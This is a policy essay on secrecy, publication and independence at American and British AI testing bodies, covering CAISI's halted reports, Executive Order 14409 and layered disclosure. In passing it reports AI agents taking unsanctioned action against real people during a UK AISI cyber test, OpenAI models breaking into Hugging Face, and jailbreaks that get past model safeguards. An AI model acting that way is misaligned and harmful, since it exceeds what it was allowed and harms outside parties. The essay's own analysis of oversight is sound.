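Secrecy can also keep an exaggerated finding from being challenged. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing an undisclosed security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. According to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter signed by five Democrats, the concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak, and the department lifted the last restrictions after eighteen days. The order may have been justified, but outsiders couldn't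 judge whether the flaw was serious enough to warrant it.

### How the American centre stopped publishing

In the year before the halt, CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek's models and of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST also lists the centre's work on methods, such as the statistics of model testing and ways of monitoring models after release.

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing reports on its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's account, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. They reportedly meant it as a pause while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier and which set up a classified process for testing models'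 cyber abilities. Concern was growing at the time that criminals or terrorists could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and share its results within the government.

A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Gizmodo also describes a fight inside the administration over who should review models, with some officials complaining that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. The halt may therefore have had as much to do with that rivalry as with security. In May, before the order existed, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer. Security seems an unlikely reason for that removal, because it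 is hard to see how a hacker could have used the page.

The centre kept publishing after June, so the ABC News statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. It finished its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared nine days later. The joint British and American report on Kimi K3 came out a week after that model's release, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 followed in September. The halt seems to cover reports on leading American models. The centre had published no report devoted to a named American model since it was renamed in 2025, so the public mainly lost reports it might have expected from the new testing agreements.

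This pattern fits the security explanation poorly. Publishing a hacking score is riskier for an open-weight Chinese model, which a criminal could download and use the same day, than for a closed American model, whose developer can still block accounts and repair weaknesses. The Kimi K3 report also disclosed a good deal about American models' hacking ability, which was apparently considered acceptable to publish as evidence of a lead over China. On 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, UK AISI and CAISI found that the most capable models gained full control of the target in 20 on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The report doesn't name the models included in that average.

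A more innocent explanation is that the centre is protecting trade secrets. It tests American models under agreements with their developers, often before release, whereas a Chinese model with public weights has few secrets left. This explains the difference better than fear of attackers does, although it isn't the reason officials reportedly gave.

### The questions from Congress

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, was among the first to object. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, he supported the classified work but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the DeepSeek reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

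In the U.S. Senate letter of 3 August, the five Democratic senators asked what public standards the administration uses to decide that a model is too dangerous, whether outside experts can take part in the testing, and how a company can answer a finding against it. They also asked how officials record the changes they informally request from companies. They requested an unclassified reply within thirty days, with a classified annex if necessary. The senators worried that customers who can't predict Washington's decisions will turn to Chinese models.

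Ten days later Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify blocking the centre's reports, and gave him until 1 September. Khanna also complained that the centre no longer published findings on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship. Trump's AI Action Plan had called for the centre to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". The centre's report on Kimi K2 Thinking covered propaganda and censorship, but the main findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't mention them.

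Fear of helping attackers can't explain this omission, because knowing that a chatbot repeats party slogans doesn't help anyone break into a network. But Khanna may have been wrong to call it a refusal to publish. The Kimi K3 report was a preliminary study of hacking, and the centre may not have run the propaganda tests. Outsiders can't tell whether it skipped the tests or withheld the results. Khanna's last question, whether the centre will test future Chinese models for propaganda, was a sensible way to find out.

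The rules for the new testing system also stayed secret. The administration finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two more senators had asked about the industry's influence on the document. Cairncross's office then declined to give key papers about the framework to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported around the start of November. The public therefore can't see which parts of the tests, if any, companies helped to write.

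In November, the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. The pause was meant to last until officials had carried out the order, so it could arguably have ended when they finished the framework in August, but nobody has announced its end. The centre, now called CAISSI, can still publish on methods, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) shows. The centre's official description tasks it with leading "unclassified evaluations" but does not specify who decides whether to publish them, and an unclassified report can stay unpublished indefinitely.

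### AISI and Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it could build complete cyberattacks without human help. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The think tank CEPA reports that AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to assess the model's safety. Within a week, AISI published an evaluation warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

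The speed was useful because it gave organisations that heeded the British warning some time to prepare. About five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind and no meaningful safeguards. But the episode is weak evidence of AISI's independence, because the finding was not unwelcome to anyone who could have stopped it. Anthropic had already announced that the model was dangerous, and British ministers had made no promise that depended on its being safe.

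UK AISI's report on its own accident is better evidence. The institute wrote that during a routine cyber test, AI agents "took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", and it published what it had found and how it was responding. This was embarrassing for both the testers and the ministers responsible for them. Still, silence would have been risky, because those affected might have gone public first.

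AISI doesn't appear to have published a rule on who approves its reports. It belongs to a government department and has no statute of its own, so a minister could presumably hold a report back. It seems to be free to publish in practice but not by law, and a new minister could end that freedom as quietly as American officials ended CAISI's.

Outsiders can see only part of what AISI withholds. Its July 2026 study of open-weight models cites results from its own internal tests in 2025, so it evidently leaves some findings unpublished for months. Its partnership with Google DeepMind provides for joint publications, and a co-author can usually object to a draft, even without the formal rights over reports that some companies have negotiated with private evaluators. CEPA credits the institute with evaluating more than thirty frontier models and finding major gaps in the safeguards of every leading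 one. A public register of those tests would show how many never led to a report.

### What a missing report means

Suppose an institute tests 100 models and finds a serious danger in 20 of them. Officials suppress 80% of the reports on those 20, which is 16. Ordinary delays, such as illness or slow legal review, hold up 10% of the other 80 reports, which is 8. Of the 24 models without a published report, 16 are dangerous, so a model whose report is missing has a two-in-three chance of being dangerous.

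Only a reader who knows the officials' habit can work this out. Someone who thinks every delay is ordinary will still put the risk at 20% when a report is missing. He may do worse if he judges by the institute's published reports. Only 4 of the 76 describe a serious danger, so he would put the risk at about 5%, a quarter of the true figure, even though every report he read was accurate.

Under a blanket ban, all 100 reports are missing and 20 of the models are dangerous, so even a reader who knows about the ban still puts the chance that a given model is dangerous at 20%. A blanket ban therefore hides more for an official with something to hide than suppressing only the bad reports would, though she also loses the good news. She can get part of the same effect by letting the whole institute run late. If ordinary delays hold up 40% of the clean reports, 32 of them are missing along with the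 16 suppressed ones, and only a third of the missing reports are about dangerous models.

A fixed timetable has the opposite effect because it makes innocent delays rare. If clean reports miss their date only 1% of the time, on average fewer than one of them is missing alongside the 16, and a missing report means danger about 95% of the time. The official then gains very little by suppressing it. Journalists don't need to know her habits either, since they can see that the date has passed and ask her why.

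CAISI's silence about leading American models resembles the blanket ban, so the lack of a report on one of them isn't evidence that the model passed or failed its tests. A critic would be wrong to treat the silence as proof of a cover-up, as would a company that treated it as proof that its model is safe.

The timetable works only if it starts from an event that outsiders can see, such as the public release of a model. It can't start from the beginning of a test, because testers often have to keep even the existence of a test confidential. The institute should also have to disclose publicly when it has not tested a model. Otherwise, an official could avoid an overdue report by cancelling the test.

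Deadlines can make an assessment worse, as the hurried Iraq estimate of 2002 showed. An institute that runs out of time can publish what it has and label it preliminary. The British and American testers did this with Kimi K3 in July and updated the page in August.

### Findings that help attackers

The American road safety agency publishes its crash-test data, as ABC News points out in discussing CAISSI. A report on an AI model can help people harm others, whereas nobody can use crash-test data to make a stranger's car less safe. If testers find a short prompt that makes a popular model write working malware, and the timetable forces them to publish it before the developer has fixed the fault, criminals will be able to use the prompt until the fix arrives.

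This is a good reason to withhold the prompt but a weaker one to withhold the result. The institute could report on the due date that the safeguards failed, and withhold the method until the developer has fixed them. Repairs can be quick. CEPA reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before release. Describing a weakness helps attackers much less once the developer has fixed it.

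Waiting to publish a finding about an open-weight model achieves little, because nobody can recall or repair the copies people have already downloaded. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for a competitor of Z.ai, the model's developer, but CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. That rating might help a criminal choose a tool, though he could also have downloaded the model and tried it himself. A hospital's IT staff may need the warning to know that fixing their systems has become urgent.

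The objection is much harder to answer when the result alone would help an attacker and no fix is ready. Suppose testers find that a widely used closed model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the developer expects a fix to take four months. Announcing the failure, even without the method, would show attackers which model to target. The institute should be able to delay that report.

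If a minister can grant the delay in secret, however, publication in effect requires the minister's clearance. The institute should therefore announce on the due date that it has withheld a report for security reasons, and say when someone outside the minister's office will review the decision. The announcement would help attackers work out which model the report covers. The institute could make this harder by grouping models, for instance by announcing that it had withheld two of the nine reports due that quarter. Attackers would then have to consider all nine models, while members of parliament would still know that the two reports existed and could ask to see them.

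## Classified and public channels for AI risk assessments

When an institute withholds a report from the public on security grounds, some officials can still read it through classified channels, which are open only to people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work. Intelligence agencies send most of their assessments this way. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to build a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack.

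### What secrecy gives and what it costs

Analysts who write for a few cleared readers can be blunt. A tester can call a company's safeguards useless without worrying about a lawsuit, and she can use information from a spy or from an employee who would lose his job if the company identified him. She can also describe her tests in full without the risk that developers will train their models to pass them. Hickok (2026) criticizes Trump's order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

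When an evaluation is classified, few people can check it for mistakes. Suppose three cleared reviewers read an evaluation that contains a serious error, and each has a 20% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one of them does is 49%. If the institute publishes the evaluation without its most sensitive details, each outside reader may have only a 5% chance because they see less, but the chance that at least one of twenty notices the error is 64%. These figures assume that the reviewers make independent judgments. Cleared reviewers who trained at the same agency probably tend to miss the same errors, which favours publication. But outsiders can't find an error that lies in the missing details.

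Secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. This removes the main advantage AI assessors have over intelligence analysts, who can seldom rerun anything. A leader can also release only the part of a secret assessment that helps her, and officials who know the rest may face prosecution if they correct her publicly.

### The two Iraq papers

The American intelligence agencies finished their classified estimate on Iraq's weapons on 1 October 2002. Three days later the CIA published an unclassified paper on the same subject, and a week after that Congress voted to authorise war. The public paper left out the classified estimate's hedges and dissents. It omitted the State Department's doubts about Iraq's nuclear programme and stated that all the experts agreed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. Air Force intelligence, which knew most about drones, thought Iraq's new ones were mainly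 for reconnaissance, but the public paper presented them as a way to deliver chemical and biological weapons and didn't mention the disagreement.

Neither omission seems to have protected a source. Iraq would not have identified an informant by learning that the size of a drone had led Air Force analysts to a different conclusion.

Bob Graham, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had read both papers and pressed the CIA to declassify more. On 7 October the agency released a few more passages, including a judgment that Iraq was holding back for the time being from attacking the United States. Graham voted against the war, but he could not tell the public what the dissents said. The government published the estimate's main judgments, with the State Department's dissent, in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

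Secrecy doesn't fully explain the vote, because every senator could read the complete estimate in a secure room. According to later press accounts, only a handful read beyond the summary. Busy legislators depend on journalists, experts and opponents to read long documents for them, and those people had only the public paper.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It opens with a promise to avoid "overly burdensome regulation". Section 2 covers the defense of government networks and creates a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate the search for software flaws. Section 3 covers model testing.

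Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop a classified process for testing a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government systems, decides whether a model qualifies. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the agencies decide whether to share them.

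NIST, the civilian body that houses CAISI, has only a consultative role. The lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the tests and the rules for access. The NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA about the determination itself, but need not consult NIST.

Section 3(b) of the order provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public may wait longer. Section 3(c) rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence for new models. Section 5 denies anyone a legal right to enforce the order,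 so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't rely on the order in court.

Nothing in the order requires anyone to report to Congress or the public, even on how many models the government has tested. Hickok also notes that the order gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Congressional Research Service points out that the earlier testing agreements Anthropic and OpenAI signed with NIST didn't provide for public transparency either. But NIST's testers could publish some of their results until a week after Trump signed the order, when officials reportedly told them to stop.

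### The framework completed in August

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time, after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a group of companies but did not let them scan or photograph it.

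Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework applies only to closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. One person later described the definition as the government telling companies they would know a frontier model when they were making one. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, fewer employees could work with it, and detailed logs would show who used it. Several officials would take part, with no single office in charge.

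Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their public release. This saves the government from testing versions that will soon change, but by then a company may have used the model internally for months. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found that the framework had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

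Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) argued that officials were choosing, without oversight, which companies could release products and which customers could have them. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages. According to the government's index, as described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), one record is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

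There is a reasonable case for hiding the partners' names, since a list of banks and utilities with an unreleased model would show thieves where to look for it. The case for hiding the framework is weaker, because officials had already shown it to a group of companies. The government also relied partly on a national security exemption that covers only classified information, although Constantin had described the framework as unclassified. She may have been wrong, or officials may have classified it later.

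### For and against the secret process

In a statement quoted by PBS, the White House said that laboratories would cooperate voluntarily, sharing advanced models to help secure infrastructure and government networks. It denied that it was overseeing all new models and said that such oversight would harm free speech and innovation. The case for putting the NSA in charge rests mostly on skill. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, considers it the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test the best models by attacking them and to handle an encryption emergency.

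Several security analysts welcomed the order. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collected the views of their colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Rosen saw the classified benchmarks as a step towards a more systematic approach, but wanted a balance between security, transparency and oversight by Congress. Theo Bearman objected that the benchmarking gave no apparent role to outside evaluators and covered only hacking, leaving out biological weapons and automated AI research. O'Brien wanted the NSA to consider models that companies never intend to release. If the government extended the process in these ways, more people would have to see its results.

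The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA director's role in both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, because nobody outside is equipped to catch a mistake. It proposes using assessors from federally funded research centres, which have cleared staff and take no money from AI developers. This would protect the assessments from the companies, but less so from the government, because the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to, sponsors these centres.

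De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may inspect powerful models before release, but objects to officials doing so without published rules. Her example is export controls, where the government has for decades published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that bring a product under control, while keeping its assessment methods secret. For AI models, she wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, a time limit after which the company may release the model, and yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and what it decided.

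Hacking ability has no unit as clear as key length, but De Mooy asks for categories of ability, not an exact passing score. Categories would give away much less than the score, which a developer could use to train a model to fall just below it. Secrecy can also discourage companies from joining a voluntary system. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies left out of the briefings would not join because they knew too little about the rules.

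The process may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" in secret, and compares this to a hidden regulatory regime. He names neither the models nor his sources, and he thinks the government's approach is sensible. If he is right, nobody without a clearance can find out whether officials prevented serious harm or blocked a safe product from a company they disliked.

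### Layered disclosure

In their article on AI regulation, Vinh Nguyen (formerly the NSA's chief AI officer), Elham Tabassi (formerly NIST's chief AI adviser) and Kat Duffy propose dividing each result into layers. The public would get an unclassified rating, the developer would get confidential findings about its model, and only cleared officials would see the details of dangerous capabilities. A small cleared group inside the intelligence agencies would share what it knew about real threats so that the tests reflected them, but the government would not write the tests.

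They designed the layers for the industry-funded standards body that Hassabis proposed, but the NSA could add them to its process without changing who does the testing. They also insist on settling the layers before the first classified finding, because officials classify more and more when nobody has set a limit. Settling them early also matters because officials who already have a finding in front of them know whom publication would embarrass and can choose the rule accordingly.

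Testers might find that an unreleased model, given a month on a very large computer, can forge the digital signatures banks use to approve payments. The classified assessment would then contain the method, the affected algorithm and a list of exposed government systems. The company would learn which of its model's results the testers had confirmed and how it must protect the model from theft. The public would see a rating, perhaps "severe, but not immediate".

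The banks fit badly into this scheme because they have to replace the signatures but are neither cleared officials nor the model's developer. If a safe replacement already exists, a public rating with advice to switch is enough, and the banks don't need to know how the attack works. If no replacement exists, the same rating would alarm their customers and encourage rival states to search for the flaw. The testers would then need to add a layer of disclosure for the engineers who can build a replacement, and set a date for reviewing the delay in publication.

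The NSA has a conflict of interest. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so some of its officials may want to keep the flaw secret and use it. This is a reason to let someone outside the agency decide when to release the public part of the assessment.

VandeHei reports that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, though it is unclear whether all of them did, and the matter stayed secret for months. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant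 threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings rattled markets.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They didn't name any algorithm and said they had consulted the government closely "on what to disclose and when". They urged everyone to move to NIST's newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses don't affect.

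The companies and the government had in effect improvised the layers, and the most important part worked, because organisations learned what to do without learning how to attack anyone. The confusion came from the public layer. Both notices of 2 December could be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but readers had no common scale for comparing them. A rating system agreed in advance that graded severity and urgency separately would probably have avoided that confusion. It would not have settled whether to tell the public in the summer, and outsiders still can't judge whether the months of silence gave defenders a head start or deprived them of one.

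### Committees, inspectors and published judgments

When an assessment has classified and public versions, differences between them can mislead readers, as happened with the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. An official can write a mild public rating for an alarming classified finding, or the reverse, so someone with access to both versions has to compare them.

Congress's intelligence committees are one candidate. American law requires intelligence agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and they can hold closed hearings and cut budgets. But officials could argue that testing a company's model isn't an intelligence activity, so Congress would do better to explicitly require reports on such testing. Like Graham, committee members may also know that a public statement is misleading but be unable to explain why. Senate rules allow the Senate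 to publish classified material over a president's objection, but senators have been very reluctant to do so.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee needs the prime minister's clearance before it can publish. It sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019. He cleared it only after the December election, and it did not come out until the following July, partly because the new parliament was slow to appoint a committee.

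An inspector general, who investigates a department from the inside, can read drafts and emails and notice discrepancies that a committee wouldn't know to ask about. But inspectors are slow. Central Command's analysts complained in 2015 that their reports were being rewritten, and the Pentagon's inspector general didn't report until 2017. A company would replace a frontier model several times in that period. Inspectors also mostly ask whether officials followed the rules, so they might confirm that the NSA applied its threshold honestly without asking whether the threshold was set at the right level.

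Published key judgments, the main conclusions of a classified estimate, are the only one of these substitutes that lets outsiders argue with the content. How well outsiders can do this depends on how the agencies produce the published text. In 2007 they released the Iran estimate's own key judgments, so critics could find the footnote that limited the opening sentence. The paper released in 2002 had been edited separately, and nobody without a clearance could see what was missing. The drawback of publishing key judgments is some loss of candour. Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, had said weeks before the Iran release that he didn't want to publish such judgments, because analysts who expected a public debate might write with it in mind.

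The public report on an AI test should copy the rating, its confidence level and any dissent word for word from the classified report. The inspector general could check the copy within a fixed number of days, and the committees would receive both versions. Checking wording is a much smaller job than a two-year investigation and does not require judging the science. If someone disputes the science, the inspector general would need to borrow cryptographers with clearances. The federally funded research centres employ some, though a number of them already work for the NSA.

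## Staffing, appointment and dismissal

Analysts censor themselves when they soften or withhold a judgment they believe the evidence supports, without being asked to, to avoid punishment. An inspector can check that a public summary matches a classified report, but he won't find a judgment that analysts left out of both because they feared for their jobs.

A single dismissal can lead officials at several levels to soften a finding. When Gabbard removed the National Intelligence Council's leaders and Trump removed the government's chief labour statistician, whatever their motives, people in similar posts could see that an unwelcome finding might lose them their jobs. Suppose a tester whose director has just been dismissed thinks there is a 40% chance that criminals will break a model's safeguards within a week. She reports 36% to be safe. Her team leader, the deputy director and the new director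 each cut the figure they receive by another tenth, so the minister reads 26%, even though nobody has made a change large enough to complain about.

Self-censorship is hard to prove because the tester may never have written down the higher figure, so an investigator has no earlier draft to compare. If asked, she can truthfully say that nobody pressured her, and she may sincerely believe that she was only being careful. People who know otherwise have the most reason to keep quiet. The former officials whom ABC News cited on CAISSI's ties to the White House stayed anonymous to protect current staff. Their anonymity is evidence of fear around the centre, but not evidence that anyone there has softened a finding.

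Inspectors general are the nearest American comparison. *Trump Administration's Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*, by the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), argues that they have said little about the administration's misconduct since Trump fired many of them in January 2025. He left most of the posts without nominees for more than eight months, while career officials ran the offices. Fear could explain why they have said little, but so could the staff cuts that CBPP (2025) also describes.

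Researchers could detect self-censorship more easily at AI institutes than at intelligence agencies, because the British and American institutes sometimes test the same model. If their ratings had matched for a year, and the American ratings became milder after a dismissal, self-censorship would be a good explanation. Outsiders can't make this comparison for American models while CAISI, the American institute, publishes no reports on them.

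### Who can remove the head of each body

No statute creates CAISSI, so none gives its director a fixed term or limits the grounds for removal. The Commerce Department chooses the director, though the White House has reportedly overruled it once. The large draft bill that Kelley describes would leave the appointment with the commerce secretary. In American law, whoever appoints an official can normally dismiss them, unless Congress provides otherwise.

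AISI has no statute either, but its staff are civil servants. British law requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after an open competition, with some exceptions, and a minister can't normally dismiss one personally. These rules protect AISI's directors more from an angry minister than from a government determined to remove them. In September 2022, for example, Liz Truss's government removed Tom Scholar, the Treasury's most senior official, within days of taking office. The head of the EU AI Office has the job security of a Commission official, though the Commission can move senior officials to other posts.

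### The American centre since 2025

In February 2025 Axios reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs and that the cuts would gut the US AI Safety Institute. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) put the expected cuts at up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. Probation in American agencies typically lasts a year, and most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier.

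The cuts were much smaller than people had feared. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees in early March, 42 of them from the offices handling subsidies for semiconductor factories, and Axios (2025) found no technical staff among them. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) reported a dispute over whether the dismissals were legal, since a California court had just ruled that the government's personnel office had no authority to order agencies to fire people. Nine days later Reich said most of the institute's staff were still there and the few who had gone, including himself, had left by choice. But he had left in January partly because he was uncertain about the institute's future. A threat to an office's jobs can drive out people who are never dismissed, and those with the best offers elsewhere can leave most easily.

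In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the centre, by then called CAISI. He left after four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*, reports that a Commerce official explained only that the department had changed direction during his onboarding. The trade publication MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

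It is reasonable to object to a recent Anthropic employee running the body that tests Anthropic's models. But the department presumably knew his career when it chose him, and it did not mention a conflict of interest in the explanation it gave Mitchell. If the White House removed him because it was quarrelling with Anthropic, the remaining staff had reason to worry about their own connections to the company. A worried tester might try to prove her loyalty by judging Anthropic's models too harshly, so the fear could lead staff to exaggerate threats as easily as to understate them.

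Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had a more conventional government career. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director, NIST Chief Raman to Serve* (Bennet, 2026) lists senior research posts at the Energy Department and the Navy, and three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department gave no reason for the resignation, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In April the department had announced him simply as "the next Director", which doesn't suggest a temporary appointment, though the official may still be right.

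Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean, took over as acting director. He had become head of NIST three weeks before Fall left. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks" but had not done so sixteen weeks later. Raman must also run all of NIST, and as a presidential appointee he can lose both jobs at once.

The directors' tenures score badly on both of Hanretty and Koop's measures of actual independence. Kelly left within weeks of a change of government, after about a year in the post. Burns served four days and Fall three months. The three averaged 0.42 years, which gives a turnover score of 2.4, nearly ten times that of an agency whose heads stay for four years. Three people are a small sample, and nobody has publicly linked any of the departures to a test result. Still, a director who expects to leave within months can do little to protect her staff.

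### Money and pay

CAISI received $10 million for 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raised the 2026 total to about $15 million. These two figures explain why ABC News puts the budget of Britain's AISI at eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Either ratio implies that Britain spends $80 million to $90 million a year. AISI also has more than three times the staff.

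IFP, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027. IFP assumes that each technical employee earns $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and costs about $350,000 with overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computers. A team that small is easier to intimidate, because anyone who dislikes a finding about biological weapons can guess which two or three people wrote it.

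AISI doesn't seem to pay much more per person. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered researchers between about £65,000 and £145,000, with a special technical allowance making up more than half of the top figure. At recent exchange rates, £145,000 is close to the American ceiling, and AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. AISI has still recruited from those companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had led safety research at Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI. Money for a large team and steadier political support may have attracted them more than the salary.

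Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI struggles to hire testers who could earn more in industry. He wants them to come for "tours of duty". A House draft would let the centre pay "critical technical experts" more than the usual government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Higher pay would help with independence as well as recruitment, because testers who can afford to stay have less need to please a future employer.

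### Believers and future employees

Critics accuse the safety institutes of hiring people already convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the charge has some basis. Paul Christiano, who joined the American institute in April 2024 and became its head of AI safety, had written a year earlier that the chance of an AI takeover was about one in five. Reich, who started on the same day, had been on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell when it created Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. Transformer reports that the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but discloses that its own main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

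The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) makes a related accusation about the White House. Jason Matheny, a senior adviser to President Biden, used a little-known law to bring in staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and these staff had ties to a nonprofit whose funders included a major Anthropic investor. But Matheny left in June 2022, more than a year before the institute existed. People who worry about AI may also back the same rules as Anthropic without wanting to help the company.

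Christiano's opinion about AI takeover doesn't make a test result wrong. CAISI's reports on Chinese models include mixed results and state their limits, which is not what one would expect from alarmists. His opinion could have more influence on which tests the centre runs than on their results, and readers of its reports would be unlikely to notice.

Defenders are right that some of the expertise exists nowhere else. Few people outside AI companies and safety research know how to test whether a model is deceiving its examiners, and most of those who learned did so because the possibility worried them. The argument is much less true of hacking, chemistry and statistics, where an institute can recruit from security agencies and universities. In September 2025, for example, AISI appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as its interim director. An institute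 that can't find a sceptical expert on deception can therefore still put a sceptical statistician on the team that tests for it.

The other accusation is that testers will go easy on companies they have worked for or hope to join. Kelly joined Anthropic in 2025, after leaving the institute. Kratsios's two-year tours of duty would make such moves normal, because staff would need new jobs afterwards. But a company might also want to hire a tester who had embarrassed it by finding its mistakes. Nobody has shown that an institute's staff altered a result for a future employer, though this would be as hard to detect as self-censorship.

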